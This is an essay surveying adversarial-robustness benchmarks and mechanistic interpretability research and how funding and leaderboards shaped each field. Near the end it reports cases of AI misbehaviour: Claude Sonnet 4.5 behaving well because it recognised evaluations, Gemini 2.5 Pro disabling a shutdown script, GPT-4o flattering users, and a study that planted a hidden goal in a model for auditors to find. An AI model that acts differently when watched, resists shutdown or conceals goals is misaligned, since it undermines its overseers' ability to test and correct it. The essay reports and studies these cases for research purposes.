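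All thirteen defences that Tramèr and his co-authors tested failed, but they had chosen the defences to illustrate a variety of strategies, not drawn them at random. Croce and Hein's survey is better evidence of how common the problem was. They tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. For 13 models, roughly a quarter, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

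### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without expert adjustment. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. The search begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
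2. The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, that is all of them.
3. A search for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. A search that uses no gradients at all. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image and looks only at the model's outputs.

The new loss deals with the rescaling problem. In its basic form it is

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

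where z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator measures how far the correct label is ahead of its strongest rival. If someone multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor and the loss doesn't change.

Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become the minimum test that any new defence has to pass, and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

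Later that year, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences. On the main CIFAR-10 list, the attacker knows the whole model and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Separate lists cover an L2 limit of 0.5, a harder dataset with 100 labels, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Anyone may submit a defence if a public paper describes it and they share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. The organisers also publish any stronger attack that outsiders report, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

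This seems to conflict with the conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and colleagues dealt with this mainly by excluding models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image. They acknowledged that these exclusions could bias the ranking, but thought reliable scores were more important than accepting every kind of defence.

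AutoAttack also uses its gradient-free attack to detect misleading gradients. An attacker who can see the gradients should do better than one who can't, so if the gradient-free attack finds many extra errors, the gradients are probably misleading. The program prints a warning when that attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. For one defence, whose inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack measured 18.50% and printed the warning. Running the gradient-free attack with 30 restarts lowered the figure to 7.40%.

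### What a newcomer gained

A student who wanted to work on adversarial robustness after 2020 could start almost immediately. The task was fixed, and the organisers offered more than 80 trained models, each loadable with two lines of code. Evaluating a new model took a similarly short command. The student could then compare it with models of the same size and see within days whether a new idea helped.

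The student also didn't have to explain why the problem mattered. Croce and colleagues took their limits on how much an attack could change an input from the existing literature, and most of the models they listed came from papers at leading conferences. A higher score was a recognised result that reviewers could check. Someone who proposes a new problem in AI safety usually has to define success and persuade others that the problem is worth solving. This probably increased the field's reach, but nobody appears to have counted the people who entered because of the ranking.

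Reaching the top of the leaderboard was harder. The best 2021 models that relied on synthetic images trained on 1 million to 100 million of them. The current leader used 300 million and a very large network. A student without that much computing power could still compete among small networks, or try to improve someone else's model after training.

MeanSparse, a method from June 2024, took the second route. Its developers modified networks that others had trained, including two near the top of the CIFAR-10 list. Under AutoAttack, one network's accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% and the other's from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been the highest score on the list. According to RobustBench, an attack tailored to MeanSparse then lowered their scores to 68.94% and 73.10%, both below those of the original networks. The episode illustrates both the temptation to optimise for a standard test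 and the value of letting outsiders challenge the result.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, because it uses the uncorrected AutoAttack scores.

Bunzel mainly examines the accuracy on ordinary images that models usually lose when they are trained to resist attacks. This loss doesn't affect a model's rank, and he found that papers rarely report how well an undefended model would do. Across the 98 defended models on the main CIFAR-10 list, accuracy on ordinary images averaged 7.6 percentage points lower than that of an undefended network with the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only networks with exactly the same design.

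How much ordinary accuracy a robust model loses depends heavily on which undefended model it is compared with. The leading CIFAR-10 model gets 93.68% of ordinary images right, 1.1 points less than the undefended network that the organisers list for reference and 5.8 points less than the best undefended classifier of any design. RobustBench publishes ordinary accuracy beside robust accuracy, so readers can see part of the trade-off, but it ranks models only by robust accuracy.

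### Progress and plateau

On 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024), with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The best result from each year shows how the field reached that accuracy.

| Year of the paper | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model |
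|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 entry is adversarial training by Mądry's group, whose reported 46% accuracy under attack has held up well. The results reported for some other defences have not held up. Four published between 2019 and 2020 label about 90% of ordinary images correctly but score below 1.5% under attack, compared with zero for an undefended network.

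In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a similar graph. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, he was fairly optimistic because robust accuracy had been improving steadily. Extending the line would have put it at something like 90% by the time of his talk, but he said the field had reached a plateau.

The table allows a rough check of his extrapolation. Between the 2018 conference and October 2020, the odds of a correct answer under attack rose from 0.79 to 1.93, or by about 43% a year. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, robust accuracy would have reached about 88% by mid-2024, but it was 73.71%. "Plateau" is a little strong for a rise of nearly eight points in four years, but progress certainly slowed. The best methods also remained similar. In 2020 Croce and colleagues noted that the top entries were still variants of adversarial training, with additions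 such as extra data, and the current leader uses the same approach with far more synthetic images.

None of the 98 models that Bunzel took from the list is from after 2024. This could mean that nobody has beaten the record or that researchers have lost interest in submitting, so it is only weak evidence that progress has stopped completely.

Carlini also gave a recorded demonstration of an attack on a defence published earlier that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the inventors' own attack, accuracy on a subset of the images rose to 100%. An attack is supposed to follow the gradient in the direction that makes the model worse, so the rise was a clear sign that something was wrong. He changed one character in the code to reverse the search direction, and accuracy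 fell to 5%.

Carlini was particularly worried because researchers know how to test robustness best in image classifiers. If experts still made such mistakes there after more than 9,000 papers, he expected worse for language models. He suggested that progress on images may have been slow partly because the problem was too hard, since the attacker sees the entire model and can alter any pixel.

### Did rankings misdirect the field?

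Thousands of researchers competed to raise robust accuracy, many of the claims were wrong, and progress slowed. The order of events doesn't fit well with the criticism that leaderboards caused these problems. Seven of nine defences at the 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, more than two years before RobustBench existed. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because weak testing had made it very hard to tell good ideas from bad ones. The defence in Carlini's demonstration came after RobustBench, but nobody has to submit a defence to RobustBench before publishing it.

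Researchers competed over robust accuracy before there was an official ranking, so the timing doesn't rule out competition itself as a cause. A researcher whose paper depends on high robust accuracy has little reason to look for a stronger attack. If competition is a cause, though, independent testing under common rules is part of the remedy.

Researchers in the field also learned to attack their own claims, and that habit has lasted. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes an addition to existing robust models that classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each label. The method involves abrupt switches that would disable a gradient attack, and Wang warns that a naive test would create a false sense of security. He therefore attacks substitute models without this problem, including the original classifier, and tries the resulting images on the defence.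 Wang designed both the defence and the test, so an independent attack could still lower the scores, as one did with MeanSparse. Still, researchers are now expected to address the main lesson of 2018 in the paper itself.

More plausibly, the ranking kept people on a narrow problem. Its organisers warned that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in a real deployment, because the permitted changes may not represent realistic threats, but such a warning does little to change incentives. A method that made classifiers resistant to rotated pictures, or improved their uncertainty estimates, would not move up the CIFAR-10 list unless it also helped against small pixel changes. The scores can't show how many researchers would otherwise have chosen a more useful problem.

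*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Leo Schwinn and co-authors, discusses attacks on language models, where the problem is much less standardised. It criticises vague definitions and evaluations that are too complicated for others to reproduce. It also argues that researchers put too much emphasis on record-breaking attacks against companies' private models, when results on openly available models would be easier to compare. So researchers kept pursuing impressive results even where they did not agree on a fixed problem.

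Part of the difficulty, they argue, is that testing robustness now also requires deciding what counts as bad behaviour, which is an alignment question. They recommend work on smaller problems with measurable outcomes, alongside broader assessments, and ask for standardised benchmarks and leaderboards run by the research community.

In our judgement, it makes sense to separate the accuracy of a measurement from the choice of what to measure. RobustBench measures fairly reliably whether a classifier withstands changes of up to 8/255. Whoever chooses the problem must decide whether this has much to do with catastrophic risk, and a less precise measurement would not improve that choice.

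### A contest without the small-change rule

Some of the field's leading researchers proposed a benchmark for a different problem in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). In this contest, the attacker could submit any image, provided that people agreed on what it showed. The organisers included Goodfellow and Olsson, then at Google, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI.

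The task was to tell a bird from a bicycle. It was chosen because people can do it reliably and ordinary image classifiers already did it perfectly on normal photographs, but it is hard to program without machine learning. A defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer. It only had to avoid confident mistakes and get at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images right, so that it couldn't win by declining every time.

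Attackers would receive the complete model, including its code. At least three human judges would look at each image an attacker submitted, and the attack would count only if all of them were certain of the answer. One confident error by the model would break the defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the rest would go to successful attackers.

This is much closer to a safety requirement than robust accuracy is. A model that fails on 26% of images under attack can lead the CIFAR-10 ranking, but it would have lost the contest immediately. The organisers wanted protection against accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and gave the example of a self-driving car that is confident nobody is in front of it. The goal was less hopeless because the model could decline difficult cases and leave them to someone else.

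The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that altered pixels and one that rotated or shifted the picture. They knew that a defence could easily pass such a test without solving the problem, and in an appendix they described a worthless one that adds a little random noise to each image and rounds the model's output to exactly 0 or 1. It completely stopped both pixel attacks, because the rounding hid the small differences in output that one attack needed and the noise kept moving the boundary that the other had to follow.

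The warm-up went well. An undefended network kept 92.2% accuracy against rotations and shifts, but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the pixel attacks. In January 2019, an outside team reached at least 95% on all three. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on everything. (These figures leave out the 20% of images on which a model was least confident.)

In an April 2020 update, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. They apparently never launched it, so only the warm-up ran, and two of its three attacks followed the old rule of small pixel changes. The project's code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing with data from December 2025. The code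 is now in an account belonging to Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research.

The organisers don't seem to have explained publicly why they stopped, but the design took a lot of labour and money. It needed skilled attackers week after week, human judges for every image, prize money, and a board to settle disputes. RobustML, an earlier website that relied on volunteers to test defences, had a similar problem. Croce and colleagues observed that people did not submit evaluations often enough. RobustBench can instead test a new model by running a program.

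The contest would also have been much less encouraging to newcomers. A student who raises robust accuracy from 55% to 57% on a small network has a result to report, but under the contest rules a defence was broken whether it had one known error or a thousand. The organisers could have ranked defences by how long they survived or how much effort an attacker needed, although they did plan to consider smaller prizes for defences that lasted less than 90 days.

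## Case studies without a shared score

Robustness researchers could compare their methods by a single number, but mechanistic interpretability researchers usually did case studies, each closely examining one behaviour or component in one model or a few similar ones. They noticed something a model did, proposed parts that might produce it, and interfered with those parts to see whether the behaviour changed. Other researchers then judged the explanation, including whether it ruled out the obvious alternatives.

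### Induction heads

The best-known example concerns induction heads, the components that let a language model continue A B A B A with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tried to find out how much of a larger ability these heads explain. (Catherine Olsson had also helped to organise the contest over birds and bicycles.)

Olsson and her co-authors began with the observation that language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, better late in a text than near its beginning. They called this in-context learning and measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms.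 A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

The change mostly involved repetition. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

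The proposed mechanism consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached another "Mrs":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now holds the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current "Mrs" with this stored information and finds the match at "Dursley".
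3. It then raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The team looked for such heads in larger models by giving each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Memorised phrases don't help predict random tokens, so a head that predicts the repetition must be copying from earlier in the text.

The team then intervened in two ways. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing the current one with a "key", a vector stored at each earlier position. The researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key with the one before it:

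new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α during training, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The change does what the first head in the pair did, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models had never developed much in-context learning, but they did after the change, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

The other intervention was ablation, which means removing a component from a trained model and running the model without it. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. Most language models also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately, and there the same experiment was harder to interpret. The team had no ablations for its largest models. It graded its evidence as follows:

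| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time, and it sometimes came from only 15 snapshots of the whole training run. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that both changes might have a common cause. The models may have learned at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. The team also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and did more abstract things, such as following a sentence through its English, French and German versions. These examples make the larger claim more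 plausible but don't show how much of the ability these heads account for.

### What later studies changed

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, another proposed source of in-context learning. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word", and adding it to the model can make the model do the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. Removing the function-vector heads hurt performance far more than removing the induction heads, especially in larger models.

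Induction heads had seemed important in earlier ablations partly because some of them also act as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did when random heads were removed.

The two studies also measured different things. Olsson's team had used the difference in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though their lead shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore came from two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson's team had described both and explained their choice, but later readers often treated them as the same.

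Results still depend on the task and the model. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models and found that removing the MLP block in the top induction head's layer could lower the in-context learning score more than removing the head itself. In the smallest model, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

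Induction heads clearly exist and copy from context. It remains unproven that they account for most in-context learning in large models, and after almost three years of research, the evidence is against it for learning from worked examples.

### What newcomers gained, and what they had to supply

The smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt studied has 70 million parameters and 48 attention heads. Anyone can download it, and a student could remove each head one at a time with very little computing power. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call the field highly accessible for this reason, and add that experts answer questions on open forums and chat servers.

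An experienced researcher published a list of 200 open problems for beginners, many of them about tiny models. A popular kind of project is to train a small network on a simple task and work out what it has learned.

In one such case, the task was addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A one-layer model trained on a third of the possible sums first memorised them, and much later became good at the rest quite suddenly. Its parameters showed that it represents each number as a rotation around a circle, so 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn. Adding 50/113 of a turn gives one complete turn plus 37/113, and the complete turn makes no difference. When the researchers deleted everything that would be irrelevant if this explanation were correct, performance sometimes improved. They could also see the method forming gradually while the model's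 accuracy on new sums stayed flat.

A newcomer could contribute a case study that clearly explained one previously unexplained behaviour, without having to beat anyone's record. This probably opened the field to more people without large budgets.

Newcomers to interpretability had to decide what was worth explaining. Unlike the robustness rankings, an unexplained circuit came with no accepted reason to study it and no score to show when an idea was failing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that curiosity-driven work requires more "research taste" than work on a set task, and that researchers can easily spend months on something interesting but unimportant. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising and advises less experienced researchers to adopt at least a tentative task.

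Having to choose a question may have made some people think about why it mattered, including for safety. But curiosity was an acceptable reason for choosing one, so people could do this kind of research without thinking about catastrophic risk.

### How errors persist

A critic on one of the safety community's forums argued that interpretability researchers had picked up the habits of mainstream machine learning without its safeguard. In most of machine learning, a public benchmark quietly eliminates bad ideas, so people can move fast, use weak statistics and still end up with something useful. No benchmark shows whether a network's internals "now make sense". The critic named saliency maps, the study of single neurons and sparse autoencoders as ideas that attracted great excitement and then stalled, when follow-up work found much of the insight to be noise or true only in hand-picked cases.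 (The critic admitted that this was perhaps a bit harsh.)

The post also described an experiment on the 6502, an old computer chip whose workings engineers know completely. Scientists studied it with the standard tools of neuroscience, including removing parts, and got plausible results that entirely missed how the chip processes information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a similar embarrassment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately left out a correction for making thousands of comparisons at once, standard software reported brain activity that tracked the emotions in the pictures.

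Méloux and his co-authors gave BERT, a language model, random parameters and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still predict, to some extent, whether the reviews were positive. The model had learned nothing, so it couldn't have been representing sentiment. Presumably its activity still reflected which words were in each sentence, and the classifier learned from those.

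The remedy here is to run the same analysis on a random network and see whether the trained one does better. Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. They are more concerned that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. If either of two components can produce a behaviour alone, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives.

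Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper then found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Medicine and other fields where such explanations might be most useful can't rely on claims of this kind. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They accept that the field began informally, but think it now has enough experience to set some minimum standards.

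The history of induction heads partly supports these worries. Several studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads with two functions, and researchers might have noticed this sooner with a common standard for ablations. But robustness researchers had an agreed measure and still published one failed defence after another. The measure did give them a decisive way to refute a claim. Finding altered images that fool a supposedly robust classifier disproves the claim that it is robust, whereas a wrong explanation of a circuit can happen to fit many observations.

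### Two replies

Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field does have shared standards. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who described young sciences as having no agreed theories, methods or criteria for what counts as a contribution. In Sharkey's view, interpretability took all of these from computational neuroscience. In 1959, neuroscientists were already looking for the images that most excite a single brain cell, and they have long disabled parts of the brain by cooling or burning them. They counted finding a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston as a discovery, and interpretability researchers did much the same with an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

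This is a good answer to the claim that anything goes, but a much weaker answer to the worry about errors, because the tools that failed on the 6502 chip also came from neuroscience. Sharkey himself says that computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress, and that the current wave of interpretability based on sparse autoencoders has entered a crisis. He also accepts that someone who sees the field as part of machine learning could reasonably say it has no paradigm yet.

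Christopher Potts defends the field on different grounds in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that people designed and built neural networks, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not discouraged from studying. He also argues that explanations have already led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve a family of language models that work without standard attention. Using an explanation to build something better tests that explanation, even if nobody has defined a score.

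Potts concedes more about safety. He hopes that interpretability will eventually make AI safer but thinks it had not come close to doing so by August 2025. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not need to find a circuit to do this. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would invest first in a massive amount of adversarial testing and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of choosing only toy problems and hoping that others will apply the methods.

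### Interpretability gets its own benchmarks

In 2025, researchers began to supply some of the missing measurements. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced two public leaderboards covering four tasks. One ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept.

A typical task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, the benchmark leaves its connections alone and replaces everything outside it with the values the model would have computed for a different sentence, for instance one where the answer is "John". If the circuit really does the work, the model should still prefer "Mary". The formula is

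f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers one name to the other, N is the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with everything replaced. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 4 points, the fully replaced one favours "John" by 4, and the circuit favours "Mary" by 2. Then f is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

A circuit containing the whole model would score 1 without explaining anything, so the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The first score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards small circuits that perform well. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that hurt performance, so the second score measures the gap between the curve and 1, in either direction. This score suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

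Sparse autoencoders are the field's most popular tool, but the features they found were no better than ordinary neurons for locating concepts. A method that used labelled examples did best. Mueller and colleagues nonetheless took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, examined sparse autoencoders more closely. Developers train an autoencoder to rewrite a model's activity x as a list of features h, most of them zero, from which it can rebuild an approximation x̂. They minimise

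‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

so that the reconstruction is accurate but uses few features. Most new designs had claimed success by improving this trade-off. Karvonen and his co-authors point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could in theory rebuild everything perfectly with one feature at a time and provide no insight at all. They evaluated more than 200 autoencoders with eight measures, and found that better results on the usual ones did not reliably bring practical gains. One design looked slightly worse by the old standard but was much better at separating concepts.

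A year later, Chanin, one of the benchmark's co-authors, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that two of its measures should not be used. At some settings, both fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. He also trained four similar designs three times each. On many measures, a different design won each time, so the result of a single comparison would mostly be noise.

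Robust accuracy is hard to compute, but it has a true value. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so benchmark designers have to use indirect measures or build artificial cases where they know the answer. Both options have drawbacks, because a model trained normally may not have learned the algorithm its testers expect, and one forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble real models.

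### The pragmatic turn

The Google DeepMind team's broader conclusion was that it learned more from practical tests than from reconstruction error. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error meant for understanding a model. In one practical test, it found that its prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly false.

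The team has since given up on complete reverse-engineering. It now chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would count as progress towards making very capable AI go well. It tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

Its main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to zero. But the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers altered its internal activity by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

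The DeepMind team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to analyse its circuits.

The team warns that proxy tasks are also subject to Goodhart's law. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss real deception.

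In 2026, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the compromise combines the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers who work with a model's internals take on extra work, but still have to compete with simpler methods that ignore the internals. Their methods are then judged by whether they beat the simpler ones, regardless of whether anyone learned something about the model. The critic's example uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Its developers acknowledge that the description may include reasoning that never took place, and nobody can trace which part of the activity produced the description. Such a tool might improve a safety metric for a while and still mislead the people who rely on it.

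DeepMind's position is broader than this suggests, because it accepts a correct prediction as a proxy task. Someone who claims that a mechanism makes a model refuse requests can predict what will happen when they remove it. But the critic is right about the incentives. The DeepMind team wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps on tasks, and a theory that needs ten years to become useful would do badly under that rule. The work on Sonnet 4.5 also began with researchers wondering what would happen if they made the model treat its situation as real use. According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey, who leads the group that did the work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way.

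### Toy circuits and hidden goals

A circuit for addition modulo 113 may be as far removed from catastrophic risk as an image of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. Continuing the pattern A B A B A is also not a dangerous ability, and a student can give a very good explanation of how a model does it without asking what a dangerous system might do.

Olsson and colleagues gave two reasons to think their subject mattered for safety. If abilities can appear abruptly in training, dangerous ones might too. A model that learns from its context is also harder to predict after a long conversation. Their experiments did not test either claim.

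The better argument for toy problems is that their lessons carry over. Interpretability has a somewhat stronger record here than the small-change problem, whose best defences seemed not to help against other attacks. Researchers discovered induction heads in two-layer models and later found them in a model with 13 billion parameters. But a component's importance can change with model size, as Yin and Steinhardt showed for induction heads. The DeepMind team holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because their findings may be quirks that don't generalise.

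An audit by Marks and colleagues (2025) is much closer to the main question about loss of control, which is whether a system that appears to behave well has other goals. They trained a hidden goal into a language model, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to uncover it. The case study covers only one model, but the findings can be checked against the known goal instead of being judged by how convincing the explanation sounds. DeepMind's team calls the exercise a test of exactly the understanding that interpretability aims for, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks where sparse autoencoders have been useful.

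The set-up is still artificial. A goal that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident, and auditors of a real system wouldn't know whether it had a hidden goal. The DeepMind team also applies its higher standard to specially constructed models like this. This kind of audit also takes more people and preparation than removing heads from a 70-million-parameter model, because one group has to train the goal into the model and keep it secret from the other.

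## Who paid for each field, and for what purpose

Funders can affect who gets hired, which problem those people work on, and which reasons they hear for working on it. These mostly affect a field's reach, relevance and orientation, respectively. A funder can easily influence one without the others. For example, a professor may accept a grant meant to reduce catastrophic risk, spend it on a student who was already going to study image classifiers, and never tell the student why the grant was given.

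Broadly, the military and industry funded robustness research, and funders concerned with AI safety funded interpretability. But Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of work on catastrophic risk, also supported some of the best-known robustness researchers.

### DARPA's robustness programme

The best-documented military funding came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for long-range research. In February 2019 it announced a four-year programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), programme manager Hava Siegelmann said that researchers had "rushed ahead" to make machine learning useful and had paid little attention to its weaknesses. The agency again used the example of the altered stop sign, and Siegelmann also worried about attacks on critical infrastructure.

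The agency called this an "acute safety challenge". A student who joined GARD would therefore have heard "safety" used about cars, infrastructure and enemies who deceive machines. The announcement did not mention systems that pursue their own goals.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the call for proposals, divided the work into these technical areas:

- **TA1.1, theory.** Teams would look for the causes of vulnerability and try to prove how well a defence could perform against a given kind of attacker.
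- **TA1.2, defences.** Teams would develop general methods that protect against whole classes of attack. DARPA excluded work aimed only at one specific attack.
- **TA2, evaluation.** A single team would build the tests. No organisation could both develop defences and run the evaluation, which dealt with the conflict of interest behind many of the field's inflated results.

DARPA, a military funder, asked researchers to work on a much broader problem than the one they had been studying. It wrote that adversarial training protects only against changes measured in one predetermined way, and that researchers often judged robustness by "simplistic measures" with little relevance to security. Gilmer and his co-authors had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

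DARPA required every team to defend classifiers of still images and also work on audio or video. The image datasets had to be on the scale of ImageNet, far larger than those many researchers used. Attackers might know everything about a model, only be able to query it, or know almost nothing. They might put a sticker on a street sign or tamper with the training data. DARPA also wanted teams to account for the time and computing power available to each side, which most attack papers left out.

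The programme would use only published attacks, and teams were not to develop new ones for their research. This rule partly conflicts with the later finding by Tramèr and colleagues that testing a defence properly means designing an attack for it. A tester can adapt a published method to a particular defence, but a strict reading of the rule would have left many weaknesses undiscovered.

In April 2020, Intel announced that it would lead one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, in a "multimillion-dollar" joint effort (Intel, 2020). The team would work on object detection, in which a model locates and names the things in a picture. It planned to use spatial, temporal and semantic coherence, presumably because a real object fits its surroundings and persists from one video frame to the next, so a stop sign that becomes a bird for a single frame would be suspicious. Intel admitted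 that such attacks were rare, but justified the work by the growing use of AI in autonomous systems and by the security of its customers.

The programme also produced free tools for other researchers. DARPA's *GARD* credits them to the contractors Two Six Technologies and MITRE, together with IBM, the University of Chicago and Google Research. The central tool, Armory, is a virtual testbed that runs known attacks against a researcher's defence in a scenario the researcher picks. Other people can then repeat the test or change the scenario. Many of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD's researchers extended. Another resource, the APRICOT dataset, is for testing object detectors against physical "patches", printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene.

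Google Research contributed a set of defences that it knew to be broken, each based on a common idea, as exercises for researchers learning to find out why defences fail. DARPA (2021) released all of this to the public, and Bruce Draper, by then the program manager, said he was "striving to create a community" that tested its work as openly as cryptographers do. So GARD offered newcomers jobs and also training in the skill that the field had most obviously lacked. The reasons for the work remained military and commercial. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* presented the tools as something the military needs before it can trust AI.

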